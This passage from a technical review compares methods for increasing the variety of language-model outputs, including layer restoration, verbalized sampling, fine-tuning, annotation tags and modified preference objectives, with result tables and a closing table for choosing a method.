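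Base-aligned collaboration switches between a base model and an aligned model while writing a single answer. The base model can supply a token where several continuations are reasonable, and the aligned model can take over where the answer needs to follow instructions. Springer and colleagues describe the method as a trade-off between variety and instruction-following. The software has to run both models and combine their output token by token.

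VS could supply extra drafts for either method, but this would give the aligned model more influence over the ideas. A useful comparison would give VS and the two-model method the same number of generated tokens, because generating and revising more text gives a method more chances to find good answers.

### Restoring selected layers

Zhang, Wang and Soh suspected that post-training reduces variety mainly in some of a model's layers. Their method, selective layer restoration (SLR), restores the base model's weights in a block of consecutive layers of the post-trained model. The resulting model is the same size and needs no more compute to run.

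To choose the block, they used 40 simple prompts, such as a request for a random integer from 0 to 5. Each prompt has a known set of one-token answers, so they could calculate two scores directly from the model's probabilities. Quality is the total probability of the valid answers, and variety is the entropy among them. They tested every continuous block and kept the one with the highest variety among those whose quality was at least 90 per cent of the aligned model's. The search took between 30 minutes and an hour per model on one A100 graphics processor.

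They then asked for 128 answers to each of the 40 open questions, testing higher temperature and VS under the same conditions. When using VS, they requested four answers per call. The table shows coverage for each model and precision averaged over the three models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 20% | 9% | 10% | 99% |
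| Temperature 1.5 | 33% | 12% | 17% | 99% |
| VS | 37% | 25% | 19% | 95% |
| SLR | 46% | 23% | 31% | 97% |
| SLR and VS | 64% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| SLR and temperature 1.5 | 62% | 41% | 51% | 96% |

These results compare like with like, so they are more informative than most comparisons between papers. SLR did better than VS on Llama and Gemma, but slightly worse on Qwen. Adding VS to SLR helped all three models. For Qwen and Gemma, however, raising the temperature of the restored model helped more than adding VS and needed no special prompt. The researchers did not test SLR, VS and a higher temperature together.

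SLR's advantage over VS may not hold for large models. The researchers who tested SLR used no model above 9 billion parameters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reached about 67 per cent average coverage with VS on mostly much larger models, although they requested 20 answers per call. Their figure is not comparable with those in the table.

SLR also increased embedding diversity in jokes, poems and stories by an average of 42.5 per cent, while a model judge's quality scores fell by 2.1 per cent. Model souping, which mixes all the base and aligned weights, increased diversity by only 27.3 per cent and lowered quality scores by 6.0 per cent. One published set of jokes from the restored Llama model still included the one about scientists not trusting atoms, which models from several other companies also produce.

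Gains on school mathematics problems look large but should be interpreted with more caution. With 64 attempts per problem, the share solved rose from 66 to 95 per cent for Llama and from 26 to 84 per cent for Gemma. However, the researchers had selected problems that the aligned model got wrong when it always took its most probable token, which favours almost any altered version of the model. A test on unselected problems would show whether the restored version also loses some answers that the original got right.

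Two reporting problems affect Qwen. Its poem and story diversity scores are identical for all three methods at temperature 1, which suggests a copying error, although leaving out the story result hardly changes the overall average. The more serious problem is in the test of whether the choice of layers matters. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, so the chosen block, layers 12 to 27 counting from zero, is the last 16 layers. Yet the paper compares restoring this block with restoring "the last 16 layers" and gives precision of 98 per cent for one and 70 per cent for the other, so one of the descriptions or results must be wrong. The Llama and Gemma results still support choosing the layers carefully.

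SLR may weaken the effects of typicality bias by removing some of what the model learned in post-training, but it doesn't correct the reward. It also doesn't necessarily restore the base model's proportions, because the search rewards an even spread over digits and letters.

### Fine-tuning on varied examples

Supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on how varied its examples are. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their four models on real survey responses. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio was within 10 per cent of the human level for every model and survey.

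Too little data could make matters worse. Qwen3.5 2B started close to the human level on the US General Social Survey, then rose to a ratio of 2.2 early in fine-tuning before it recovered. The researchers explain such results by splitting the average ratio into parts:

average ratio = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ) / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the true probability of answer i, and bᵢ is the average error in the model's estimate. Variance measures how much the estimates differ between training runs. Variance and squared bias can only increase repetition, but the last term can be negative and so reduce it. For example, if people answer yes 90 per cent of the time and a model says yes 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.83, so the model's answers are too varied. If the model says yes 98 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1.17, so its answers are too repetitive.

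The same happened with computer programs. On 2,647 coding problems, the two Qwen models' programs initially varied more than human solutions, while the two Gemma models' programs varied less. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety. The measure compared the structure of programs that Python could parse, whether or not they solved the problem.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

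|collision probability of the model − collision probability of the target| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

If the KL divergence is 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that learns the target well must therefore repeat answers about as often as it should. But a model can have exactly the right collision probability even if it makes common answers rare and rare ones common.

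Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data reduced variety in stories, which seems to contradict these results. The results differ because survey records contain many people's answers to the same question, whereas Springer and colleagues' instruction data had a narrower range than the base model's stories. In each case, more examples brought the model closer to its training data, so collecting more examples of a narrow kind can reduce variety.

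Spectrum Tuning extends fine-tuning to many tasks that have a range of possible answers, so that a model can learn to match a distribution described in its prompt or implied by examples there. This is closely related to training a model to sample answers with the probabilities it states.

### Annotations that preserve the range of ideas

Springer and colleagues propose a training method that separates choosing an idea from writing the answer. During pre-training, short tags before each passage give details such as its topic, location and characters. During fine-tuning, similar tags come before each example answer, but almost all of the training signal comes from the answer text. The model can learn to write better answers this way while keeping most of the variety of tags it learned in pre-training. In use, the model first writes its own tags and then an answer that matches them.

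The table gives the entropy of the story labels. The last column shows how much the method preserved of the variety that ordinary SFT lost.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation method | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

At 2.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests was 62.3 per cent with annotations and 62.4 per cent with ordinary SFT. At a similar level of variety, story quality was judged higher with annotations.

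The main obstacle is cost, because a developer must annotate the pre-training text and train a model from the start. When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning of the 1-billion-parameter model, it scored 7.06, much closer to the score for ordinary SFT. Omitting the tags when generating stories also removed most of the benefit for the largest model, whose score fell to 7.01.

The experiments included no preference training, so they do not show that annotations overcome typicality bias. A later DPO or RLHF stage could still favour conventional tags and writing. Users could prompt an annotated model with VS for several sets of tags before it writes, but the researchers did not test this combination.

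### Changing the preference objective

Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) changes how developers select training pairs. It compares several answers to the same prompt and prefers a rare, good answer to a common, poor one. This can offset typicality bias by giving unusual answers an advantage they would not get from an ordinary comparison. However, DivPO still needs a quality score, and a biased reward model could reject good, unusual answers before they enter a pair.

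Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), take the KL penalty apart. It combines two things that developers may want to control separately:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = cross-entropy(π, π_ref) − entropy(π)

The cross-entropy is high when the model gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. The entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. With separate weights, a for entropy and b for cross-entropy, training maximises

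average reward + a · entropy(π) − b · cross-entropy(π, π_ref)

and the optimum is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(b/a) · exp(r(x, y)/a)

Setting a and b to the same value gives ordinary RLHF. If the reward contains typicality bias of strength α, and the same reference model defines what is typical, the exponent on π_ref becomes (b + α)/a. Choosing a = b + α would make the exponent 1 and cancel the sharpening.

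In the earlier example of four equally good jokes, α was 0.5 and β was 0.25, which gave the most typical joke 64 per cent of the output. Keeping b at 0.25 but raising a to 0.75 would return the jokes to their original shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. It would also weaken the preference for real merit, because the optimum would divide the reward by 0.75 instead of 0.25. The developer also needs a reliable estimate of α on the whole-answer scale, and the published regression does not provide one.

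This adjustment cancels the effect of typicality bias without removing it from the reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that goes further and aims to make all good answers equally likely. To remove the bias at its source, developers would need preference data in which typical answers are not favored over equally good, less typical ones. SFT on varied human answers avoids the preference reward, but a later preference stage could bring the bias back. Prompts, temperature, routing and SLR leave the reward unchanged.

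All of these methods require access to training, and users can still give the trained model a VS prompt. The prompt may add little, because a model that already gives varied answers has less variety to recover.

### A choice by access, task and budget

The table lists methods by how much access to the model they need, starting with the least. "Same test" means researchers have compared the suggested method with VS on the same models and questions. Without that label, the available figures are not directly comparable, and a small trial on the user's own task is the best guide.

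| Access | Task | Small budget | Larger budget | Compared with VS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Jokes, stories and ideas | VS with k = 5, or VS-Multi if quality falls | VS within several strata, then removal of near-duplicates | Strata: no |
| Text only | Short answers that are easy to check | VS or a list prompt with k = 20 | The same prompt on two or three models that did well in a trial | Several models: no |
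| Text only | Simulated survey with known proportions | Software draws the answer, and the model writes any explanation | Separate draws for each demographic group | No |
| Sampling settings | Creative writing | VS with a modest increase in temperature | A search over temperatures and cutoffs with a minimum quality | Same test, for temperature |
| Base and aligned weights | Short answers from a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters | SLR at temperature 1.5 | SLR with VS and several temperatures | Same test, except for all three together |
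| Base and aligned weights | Synthetic training data | Base-model drafts, refined by the aligned model | The same, with checks for errors and repeated drafts | No |
| Fine-tuning | Simulated survey with real responses available | SFT on about 3,000 responses, with some held back for testing | SFT on more responses from each group | No |
| Preference training | General assistant | Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy | New preference pairs balanced for typicality | No |
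| Pre-training | New model for varied writing | Varied examples in SFT | Annotated pre-training and fine-tuning | No |
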